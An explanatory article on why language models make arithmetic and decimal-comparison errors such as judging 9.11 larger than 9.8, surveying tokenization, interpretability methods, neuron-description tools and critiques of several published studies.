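# Arithmetic and number-comparison errors in language models, and the claim that models compute with a bag of heuristics

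## How language models handle numbers, and how researchers look inside them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. They learn arithmetic mostly from their training text. They usually get short sums right but make mistakes on long sums and on some comparisons that look trivial. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find out how models arrive at their answers. Several studies conclude that a model adds by combining many partial rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a single procedure.

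Two errors come up often in this literature. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. When adding two numbers of several dozen digits, they have also gotten a long run of digits right and then failed to carry the one from a column that totals 10, which leaves the next digit one too small.

The errors puzzled people because language models could solve much harder problems. In a post of 25 July 2024, reproduced in the mailing-list entry *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the decimal comparison (with 9.9 in place of 9.8) to illustrate what he called "jagged intelligence", in which one system solves complex mathematical problems but fails at very simple ones. Models from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international mathematics competitions by the time Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested long addition in *AI-rithmetic*, yet every model that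 worked without a calculator lost accuracy as the numbers grew. People master column addition long before they can win such medals, so nobody expects a medallist to fail at it. Bie and colleagues grant that a machine could learn the two skills in a different order without contradiction, but that does not explain how the machine adds.

### From digits to tokens

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A number may be one token or several, and model families split numbers differently. The older method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. This splits numbers haphazardly. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. Many developers have since adopted fixed rules for splitting numbers.

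| Method | Models | 8302080 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 | irregular pieces |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 |
| Groups of three from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3, Claude Opus 4.1 | 830, 208, 0 |

Some of these entries are inferences. Bie and colleagues inferred how Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 split numbers into tokens by sending increasingly long numbers to the companies' token counters. Claude's count rose by one for every three digits, and Gemini's rose by one for every digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Mistral and Phi use an extra token for a leading space, so "9" takes two tokens and "10" takes three, while in Llama 3 the numbers 9, 10, 99 and 100 take one token each.

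Many tokenizers split 9.11 into "9", ".", and "11". Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the comparison error to this split, since 11 is a larger whole number than 8 or 9. This cannot be the full explanation. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so their input contains no token "11". Yet in an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8. Researchers have since looked for other causes in individual neurons.

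Grouping digits from the left measurably reduces accuracy on long sums. It makes a token's place value depend on the length of the number, a problem that *IGC* (2025) describes for Llama 3.1. For example, "830" means eight hundred and thirty on its own but 8.3 million at the start of 8302080. Singh and Strouse tested the effect with GPT-3.5 on sums of seven to nine digits. In one of their examples, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping from the left makes the inputs begin with 830 and 352 and the answer with 118, so the groups do not line up. With commas (8,302,080 + 3,529,456), the groups start from the right and do line up. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% across the test. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, and padding the prompt with extra tokens did not help, which is evidence that the gain did not come simply from familiar formatting or additional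 computation. When the answer was longer than either input, accuracy without separators fell to 8.25%. In almost all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

Language models also have difficulty with addition because they write the leading digit first, while carries travel from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the example 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, which produces no carry on its own. But the units add up to 12, and the carried one turns the 9 into 10, which raises the leading digit to 4. A model that has not worked out the units before it writes the first digit will write 3. In 555 + 448 = 1003, an example from *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), the model has to follow the carry through every column to determine that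 the answer has four digits.

In general, the leading digit of a sum depends on all the digits of both numbers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, confirmed that this affects learning by training small models on sums with the answer written backwards. Each digit of the answer then depended only on its own column and one carry, and the models learned from far fewer examples.

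### One forward pass on a short sum

If we leave spaces aside, Llama 3 reads the prompt "25 + 7 =" as four tokens: 25, +, 7 and =. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to a prediction of the next token, which here should be 32.

The network starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. It then passes the four vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). The vector kept at each token position is the residual stream. Layers add to it and do not overwrite it, and leaving out some technical steps, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule for each position as:

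new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads copy information from one token position to another. The sum depends on them because the model predicts the answer from the vector at the last position, the "=" sign, and that vector contains no information about 25 or 7 until a head copies some there. The MLP, the layer's feed-forward part, works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons. How strongly each neuron fires depends on the contents of the residual stream, and the neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that strength. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at "=" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The answer is correct if "32" has the highest score.

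Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Early MLPs process the numbers at their own positions, attention in layers 11 to 18 carries them to the last position, and MLPs around layer 20 write information about the result into the residual stream. Researchers call a subset of components like this, which together produce a given behaviour, a circuit.

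### Testing what a component does

Ablation is the simplest test. Researchers disable a component and see how the model's output changes. They either set the component's activation to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. Using the average disrupts the model less, because it keeps what the component contributes to every sum and removes only what is specific to the current one. Ablation can understate a component's importance, since if several neurons all favour the answer 32, removing one may not visibly change the output.

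Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. Stolfo and colleagues ran a model on one question and stored the activations, then ran it on a second question with different numbers and swapped in a single stored activation. Suppose the stored run is "25 + 7 =" and the second is "21 + 17 =", with the answer 38. If the swap moves probability from 38 towards 32, the component carries something that matters to the sum. Writing P for probabilities before the swap and P* for those after it, the effect is

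½ × [ (P*(32) − P(32)) / P(32) + (P(38) − P*(38)) / P*(38) ]

The researchers also used pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to separate components that carry the operands from those that carry the result. With these pairs, the MLPs around layer 20 lost most of their effect, as expected if they carry the result, while the attention modules kept theirs. Because the formula divides by probabilities that may be tiny, the researchers repeated the analysis with log probabilities and reached the same conclusions.

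A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the bag of heuristics, trained a probe for every layer and token position of Llama 3 8B to pick the right answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes could read the right answer only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. Baeumel and colleagues probed for individual digits of three-digit sums just before the model began writing the answer. In Llama 3, which writes the whole answer as one token, probes could read all three digits. In Mistral and Gemma, which write digit by digit, probe accuracy for the last digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer.

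A network can hold a quantity in a form that a probe can read and still not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what the presence of information can establish. A failed probe is not conclusive either, since a simple linear probe misses anything the network stores in a nonlinear form. Patching and ablation complement probing because they let researchers change the network and observe the effect on its output.

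Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance a proposed circuit reproduces alone. Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with averages and took the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Call that ratio N. Then

faithfulness = (N of the circuit − N with everything averaged) / (N of the full model − N with everything averaged)

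Their circuit for Llama 3 8B averaged 0.96 over the four operations, which they describe, a little generously, as 96% of the model's performance. N falls below 1 whenever another token outranks the right answer, so an average of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right. They also tested only on prompts that the full model had answered correctly. A high score identifies the parts involved but not the rule they follow, so two groups can agree on a circuit and disagree about what it computes.

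### Algorithm, memorised table or heuristic

The disagreement turns on three kinds of explanation, which make different predictions about numbers the model never met in training.

An algorithm, such as column addition, is a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a defined kind. If a model runs column addition, it should make no more errors on unfamiliar numbers than on familiar ones, at least within the range the procedure covers.

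A memorised table stores questions with their answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recall the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imagined system that mimics intelligence using only an enormous table of this kind. A table of sums should give the right answer for every pair of numbers it stores and no answer for any other pair. Such a table is implausible for long sums because it would have to be too large. There are a million pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers.

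In this literature, a heuristic is a rule that responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the score of matching answers. For 226 − 68, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that fires when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. This rule alone can't determine the answer, but if another rule raises the scores of answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 match both. Because such rules respond to patterns rather than particular pairs of numbers, a bag of them should often succeed on unseen numbers. Its errors should tend to be partial, such as an answer in the right range with a wrong digit, and to occur more often on some patterns than on others.

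A model's behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right. The small models that Lee and colleagues trained could add numbers absent from their training data, which rules out a pure lookup table. They also failed on lengths they had not trained on, even lengths between two familiar ones, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a mapping tied to particular lengths rather than a flexible algorithm. These results are consistent with heuristics, but also with a procedure that adds correctly over a fixed number of columns and cannot track position in a longer number.

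Regular errors are ambiguous in the same way, because both an algorithm and a faulty heuristic can produce them. Singh and Strouse took the wrong fourth digit as a sign of "some underlying algorithm", reasoning that fuzzy matching to remembered problems would produce less regular errors.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Its internal description usually gets shorter as this happens. They hold that simple and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in large models, so the useful question is which of them performs a given task.

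### Answers at once, written steps and calculators

Most studies of internal mechanism examine answers that a model gives immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Nikankin and colleagues used only arithmetic problems whose answer is a single token, so the model has to compute the whole answer in one forward pass. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) stresses that a model that writes one digit at a time has an easier task, because each pass only has to produce the next digit. Findings about one type of model may therefore not apply to the other, a limit that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge for their own work.

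Writing out steps also changes the task, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the text can hold a carry. For 128 + 367, one format that Lee and colleagues used records the digit 5 with a carry of 1, then the digit 9 with a carry of 0, then the digit 4 with a carry of 0, and finally the answer 495. Each line is a small problem, and models learned addition from fewer examples in this format than from sums shown with only their answers.

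In large commercial models, the gain from reasoning before answering depends on the problem. Ni tested Google's Gemini 3 on a set of elementary number tasks with hidden reasoning set to minimal and then to high. On numbers longer than the benchmark's ordinary range, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0%. Within the ordinary range it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and the high setting used about 21 times as many tokens. Written working can also simply state the mistaken reasoning, as when Qwen2.5-7B went from "11 is greater than 8" to the wrong answer, 9.11.

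When a model uses a calculator, its network doesn't compute the sum. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and it was the only system whose accuracy held up as the numbers grew longer. It still made some mistakes when it didn't call the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

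## Neuron descriptions applied to the 9.8 and 9.11 error

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons are active inside the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and lets users switch them off. The write-up, *Monitor* (2024), describes using the tool to investigate why the model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Some of the neurons that favoured the wrong answer normally respond to Bible verses, and switching off 500 such neurons raised accuracy on similar questions from 55% to 76%. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the error, but much weaker evidence that the model mistakes decimals for chapter and verse numbers.

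### Describing 458,752 neurons

The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, too many for people to inspect one by one. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had other language models write a short English description of every neuron. Monitor displays these descriptions.

The researchers ran a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages through Llama and collected the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. A specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the activating tokens highlighted, and proposed a description of the neuron. It wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and the researchers kept the best one.

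To choose between the attempts, they trained a second model, the simulator, which takes a description and predicts how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a new excerpt. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual firing. For one neuron in the last layer, a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while another about technical information and official documents scored 0.01.

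A neuron in Llama can have positive or negative activations, and different kinds of text often produce each, so every neuron has two descriptions. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases like "east coast".

The automatic descriptions had an average score of 0.61 on 100 randomly chosen neurons. A team member who wrote descriptions by hand, and could revise them to improve the score, averaged 0.55. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have biased it towards them, so the researchers repeated the comparison with an ordinary language model as the simulator. The scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the handwritten ones. The automatic descriptions are therefore about as good as a person's, but neither kind predicts firing very closely, since even a correlation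 of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation.

The descriptions are also least reliable when neurons fire moderately, which is the case that matters most for the 9.11 question. Of the 25 excerpts used to score each description, 20 were those that made the neuron fire most strongly, so a description can score well without capturing what makes the neuron fire moderately. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on an answer sometimes fire below their top range, where the description may not apply. They also found "bible" neurons firing on text that had nothing to do with the Bible.

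### Activation and attribution

Monitor can rank neurons by activation or by attribution. Activation is how strongly a neuron fires on the prompt. Many neurons fire because of something in the text but have no effect on the answer, and ranking by activation does not separate them from the neurons that do affect it.

Attribution estimates how much a neuron contributed to a particular output token:

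attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the token's score changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 for the token "11". Its attribution is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which means that setting the neuron to zero should lower the token's score by about 0.6. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of zero has an attribution of zero.

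The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as the activation falls to zero. Real networks are nonlinear, and neurons compensate for one another, so researchers still have to switch the neurons off and check whether the answer changes.

Either ranking produces a long list, so Monitor includes an "AI linter", named after the programs that flag suspicious lines of code. The linter is a language model that reads the descriptions of the highly ranked neurons, groups similar ones and points out groups that look out of place for the prompt. On the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, it produced groups about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses, among others.

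All three have an obvious link to the digits. Americans write 11 September as 9/11, gravity accelerates a falling object at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and many books of the Bible have a verse 9:8 and a verse 9:11. But the linter groups neurons by their descriptions, so mistakes in the descriptions carry over to the groups. A neuron that helps order numbered items of any kind will be put in the Bible group if the excerpts that activated it most strongly happened to be Bible verses.

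### What happened when Transluce switched the neurons off

Transluce tested the idea on 1,280 questions that compared X.Y with X.Z, where Y ranged from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. Examples are 9.8 with 9.11 and 4.6 with 4.13.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54% to 57% |
| 500 Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| A combined set from several groups | 77% or 79% |

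The write-up gives both figures for the combined set, and by either one, the other groups added little to the effect of the Bible-verse neurons.

Zeroing the Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which is too large a gain to be luck. With 1,280 questions, the standard error on an accuracy of 55% is about 1.4 points. The questions contain only 16 different pairs of endings, so they are not fully independent, but this would hardly explain a gain of that size. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy no more than chance would.

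The random neurons are a fairly weak control, however. If they came from the whole network, most would have had little to do with comparing numbers, so zeroing them would change little regardless of what the Bible-verse neurons do. A stronger control would be 500 neurons with equally high attribution on these questions but descriptions unrelated to the Bible. If zeroing those also raised accuracy to 76%, the Bible would have no special role in the explanation.

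At baseline, Llama got slightly more than half of these questions right. A model that always treated the digits after the point as a whole number would get them all wrong, since Z is always larger than Y. So the Bible-verse neurons can't be causing a fixed misreading that decides every answer. Their effect looks more like a bias in one direction on questions where the model was already close to undecided.

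That makes the choice of questions a serious problem, because the number with one decimal digit is the larger in every pair. Any change that made the model choose shorter decimals more often would raise its score, even if it became no better at comparing numbers. If the model gives both answers similar probabilities, a small bias of this kind is enough to produce many more right answers.

Pairs like 9.1 and 9.13, where the longer number is larger, would expose such a bias. The unmodified model should do well on these pairs, because even a model that wrongly reads the endings as whole numbers gets them right, since 13 is more than 1. If accuracy on them stayed high after the Bible-verse neurons were removed, the model would really be comparing decimals better. If it dropped by as much as accuracy on the original questions rose, the intervention would have replaced one bias with another.

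Transluce warned that its result might partly reflect overfitting. The research started from the 9.8 and 9.11 error and measured success on questions of the same form, so zeroing the same neurons may not help with other comparisons. Transluce also cautioned that a neuron can have several functions. Zeroing it removes all of them, and the one that affected the comparison may not be the one in the neuron's description.

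### Verses, dates, versions and tokens

The biblical explanation is that the model treats 9.8 and 9.11 as verses and confuses "later" with "larger", because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. But September 11 also comes after September 8, and version 9.11 of a program normally comes after version 9.8. All three readings compare 8 with 11 as whole numbers, so they predict the same mistake on all 1,280 questions.

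Testing numbers that make sense under only one reading could help separate the date, Bible verse and version number explanations. No month has 40 days, and no chapter of the Bible has more than 176 verses, but version numbers have no fixed upper limit. If Llama made the error as often on 9.8 and 9.180 as on 9.8 and 9.11, it could not be looking up an actual verse, though it might still be applying a pattern learned from verses.

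Gravity doesn't fit this pattern. An association with gravity explains why the model might recognise 9.8, but not why it would treat 9.11 as larger. If gravity neurons matter, they probably affect the answer in another way. Too many irrelevant associations may be active at once, obscuring a weaker signal about the size of the numbers. In that case, removing almost any group of strongly active but irrelevant neurons should help. The small extra gain from removing the combined set counts somewhat against this explanation, unless the groups overlapped or removing the Bible-verse neurons had already eliminated most of the interference.

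Ni blames the error on the split of 9.11 into tokens, which would act at an earlier stage than the neurons Transluce found. He classes the error as a failure to map written numbers to quantities in the right order, rather than a failure to carry out a procedure. Both explanations could hold, since the tokenizer could supply an "11" that looks like a whole number, and neurons trained on verses, dates and versions could then act on it. But the "11" token can't be necessary, because Qwen models make the same error and tokenize each digit separately. The error rate also depends on the format of the prompt, which none of these explanations predicts by itself.

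A tool that searches hundreds of thousands of labelled neurons for unexpected themes can find some by chance. A 2009 neuroscience experiment, described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), had a similar problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested a very large number of regions without correcting for it, and some matched by chance. The paper also reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

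Transluce's result is better supported than the salmon result, because switching the neurons off changed the answers. But concluding from this that the model is thinking of the Bible is still open to another objection that Méloux and colleagues take from neuroscience, the problem of reverse inference. A brain region that is active in fear may be active in many other states, so its activity does not show that a person is afraid. Likewise, a neuron that fires on Bible verses may fire on 9.11 for some other reason. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against explicit alternatives, which here would include dates, version numbers and the bias towards short decimals.

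### Whether a neuron has one job

The reliability of a label like "Bible verses" depends on whether each neuron has a single, identifiable function. When Monitor appeared, most researchers in the field thought neurons did not. Early studies had found neurons that responded to unrelated things. The best known, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's activations into a larger set of features that were easier to interpret.

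If superposition is common, the neurons in the Bible-verse result could be carrying a signal about numbers that has nothing to do with scripture, which Transluce would have mislabeled. Choi and colleagues themselves raised superposition as a possible reason for their misfiring "bible" neurons.

Work since late 2025 has considerably strengthened the case for analysing models by their neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which Transluce first released in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest circuits that could make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had usually measured the combined output of an MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The team also improved on ordinary attribution by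 replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations fitted to each prompt. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

The same study used the descriptions from Monitor in an experiment that is useful to compare with the 9.11 test. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The tracing method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then strengthened or reversed each group, and five of the six changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another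 state.

The Dallas example is a more demanding test than the one for Bible verses because the label predicts which new answer should appear, whereas accuracy on a two-option question can only go up or down. An equivalent test for the 9.11 error might strengthen the Bible-verse neurons and check whether the model makes the mistake more often, and whether the extra mistakes are mainly on pairs that could be verses. A weakness of the Dallas example is that the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and left the other 234 out of their explanation. Arora and colleagues say the method still needs, among other things, better descriptions and better ways of grouping neurons.

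In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to find one of the original examples. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these ends had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that at most 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

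Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to how neurons change during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated. A Bible-verse neuron could have developed the same way, first detecting verse references and later other pairs of numbers separated by a punctuation mark. Its label would then be too narrow but not arbitrary, and the biblical explanation of the error would be partly right.

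Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weight is given to weak firing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), examined strong and weak firing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations among those neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The more strongly a neuron fired, the more the model depended on it and the better a short description fitted. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with more than one distinct job.

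The descriptions of the Bible-verse neurons probably apply to the 9.11 error if those neurons fire nearly as strongly on decimals as on scripture. Weak firing across hundreds of neurons could still add up to a wrong answer, but the descriptions would then be a poor guide to what those neurons were doing.

Critics have questioned how far the new results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A network whose neurons are individually easy to describe can still be hard to understand if every token needs that many. The group did not test whether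 90% of neurons have one main job, but has said that it will. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that conclusions about neurons depend on the prompts researchers choose. The descriptions in Monitor came from ordinary web pages and chats, and a question about 9.8 and 9.11 is unusual compared with those.

The most direct evidence on labels like "Bible verses" comes from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas earlier descriptions covered only what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, so it can fire in very different contexts and make the same contribution in each. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

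One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Transluce studied. It adds the name "John" when the prompt is about either the author of the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has two unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but only one when judged by its output. The automatic description by Choi and colleagues doesn't mention the name John.

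A neuron can still be useful if its description is wrong or incomplete. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, the excerpts that activated them most strongly, and their outputs. They found that these neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. This supports using Monitor to change what a model does. But steering can succeed for reasons the description leaves out, so correcting the 9.11 error does not confirm the explanation that led to the correction.

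The John example suggests checking what the Bible-verse neurons add to the residual stream when the prompt contains 9.8 and 9.11. If they raise the score of the item with the larger whole number after the separator, and do the same for verses, dates and software versions, then they follow a more general rule, and Bible verses are only its most frequent use. That rule, which works for numbered lists but fails for decimals, would be a heuristic in the same sense as the rules Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons that help with addition.

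## Comparison errors traced to prompt format and to units

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can compare 9.8 and 9.11 correctly or incorrectly depending on the prompt's format. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested the same question in three formats. The model always failed in one and never in another, and copying part of a single layer from the successful run corrected the answer. Sandoval concluded that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers while odd-numbered heads do something else, but the evidence for this is poor. A larger study of quantities with units, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, gives better evidence that models compare by adding up rough cues, though it doesn't rule out a more exact method.

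### One question in three formats

| Format | Text around "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Q:" before it and "A:" on the next line | 100% |
| Chat | The markers of Llama's official chat template | 95% |
| Simple | "Answer:" after it | 0% |

The two numbers consist of the same tokens in all three prompts, so neither tokenization nor an association with Bible verses or dates can explain the difference by itself.

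Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Each run therefore repeats the same calculation, so the 1,000 runs amount to one observation. The 95% confidence interval that Sandoval gives for the repair, 99.7% to 100%, measures only how reliably that calculation repeats, not how well the repair works on other questions or wordings.

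The 95% for the chat format is puzzling for the same reason. A fixed calculation should fail every time or never, although tiny rounding differences between runs can occasionally change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Elsewhere in the paper, Sandoval gives the figure as 100%. To compare several models, Sandoval ran each one ten times and reports error rates such as 95% and 25%, which ten runs can't produce. In one appendix, Sandoval lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one that always gives the right answer, but that prompt always fails in the main results.

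These discrepancies make the exact rates unreliable. A small change of layout could still plausibly reverse Llama's answer to this question, since the model was nearly evenly split between the two answers on many such pairs in Transluce's test.

### Repairing the answer at layer 10

To find where the formats diverge, Sandoval used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. At layer 25 of 32, "9" became the top token in the simple format, with a probability of 22.2%. In the question-and-answer format, the top token was "both", at 36.5%, and "9" had only 0.3%. Since 9.8 and 9.11 begin with the same token, "9", a high score for it shows that the model is about to write one of the numbers but not which one. Sandoval nevertheless takes layer 25 as the point where the model selects the right answer in one format and not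 in the other.

Sandoval then tried activation patching, copying activations from a run on the simple prompt into a run on the question-and-answer prompt. Copying whole layers produced gibberish such as "://://" and "phpphp".

| Activations copied from the working run | Answers repaired |
|---|---|
| All of layer 10 | 0% |
| MLP of layer 10 | 0% |
| Attention in layer 9 or layer 11 | 0% |
| Attention in layer 10, all 32 heads | 100% |
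| Attention in layer 10, any 8 even-numbered heads | 100% |
| Attention in layer 10, 7 or fewer even-numbered heads | 0% |
| Attention in layer 10, any set of odd-numbered heads | 0% |

Sandoval attributes the gibberish to incompatible representations in the two formats, but misaligned patches are a simpler possible cause. If a patch replaced the whole residual stream at every position, the later layers would receive exactly what they received in the working run and should give the same answer. Sandoval's prompts differ in length, however, and the patches matched them position by position, up to the end of the shorter one. The "Q:" at the start shifts every later word, so the vector for one word would land on another. That could scramble the text even if the formats are compatible.

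The success at layer 10 is more informative, because the same mismatch of positions should have done harm there too. Sandoval also ran the patch in reverse, and copying the attention from the failing format into the simple one caused the error every time. If both results hold up, attention in layer 10 helps determine the answer to this question.

Sandoval is less clear about what the patch changed, sometimes describing it as copying the heads' output (the information they add to the residual stream) and sometimes their attention pattern (how much each head draws on each earlier token). The repair worked only when at least 60% of the pattern came from the working run. NYU Tandon's news item *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* misreported this threshold as a "60% accuracy improvement".

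Sandoval first suspected that the formatting tokens were drawing attention away from the numbers. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one. Sandoval dropped the idea because varying their share between 40% and 60% did not affect the error. But that range is well below 75.6%, so the test does not rule the idea out.

Changing individual neurons did not help either. Sandoval picked eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that fired more strongly in the chat format and moved their activations towards those in the simple format. Most already had nearly the same activation in both formats, so there was little to correct. This does not conflict with Transluce's result, which required switching off 500 neurons.

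The repair also has to work on other numbers, and Sandoval tried five pairs.

| Pair | Simple format | Question and answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |

The error appeared in only two of the five pairs, and the repair worked on one of them. Sandoval writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears, and gives this as 80% of the pairs. The figure is four out of five only if the three pairs without the error are counted as successes.

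Sandoval suggests that 10.9 and 10.11 behave differently because of how the tokenizer treats two-digit numbers. That is doubtful, since Llama 3's tokenizer encodes 10 as a single token, just as it does 9. The explanations based on verses, dates and software versions all predict an error on 8.7 and 8.12, but Llama compared them correctly even in the format where it fails on 9.8 and 9.11. The error therefore depends on the particular numbers as well as the format.

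### Even and odd heads

The claim about even and odd heads would be surprising if true, because a head's number is only its place in a list. Swapping heads 0 and 1, along with their weights, would leave the model's output unchanged, so there is no obvious reason why training would make even-numbered heads work differently from odd-numbered ones.

Sandoval's results are also inconsistent with each other. In one figure, each even-numbered head repairs the error alone, but a table lists a 0% success rate for single heads. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads and no smaller set achieves even partial success, which contradicts the finding that eight are enough.

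The amount of testing is also hard to believe. Sandoval reports testing every possible set of even-numbered heads and every possible set of odd-numbered heads 50 times each. There are 65,535 sets of each kind, so this would take about 6.5 million runs. But Sandoval also reports a total of "more than 3,000" trials and four to five hours of computing time. Completing 6.5 million runs in five hours would require more than 350 runs a second, although the listed settings process one prompt at a time.

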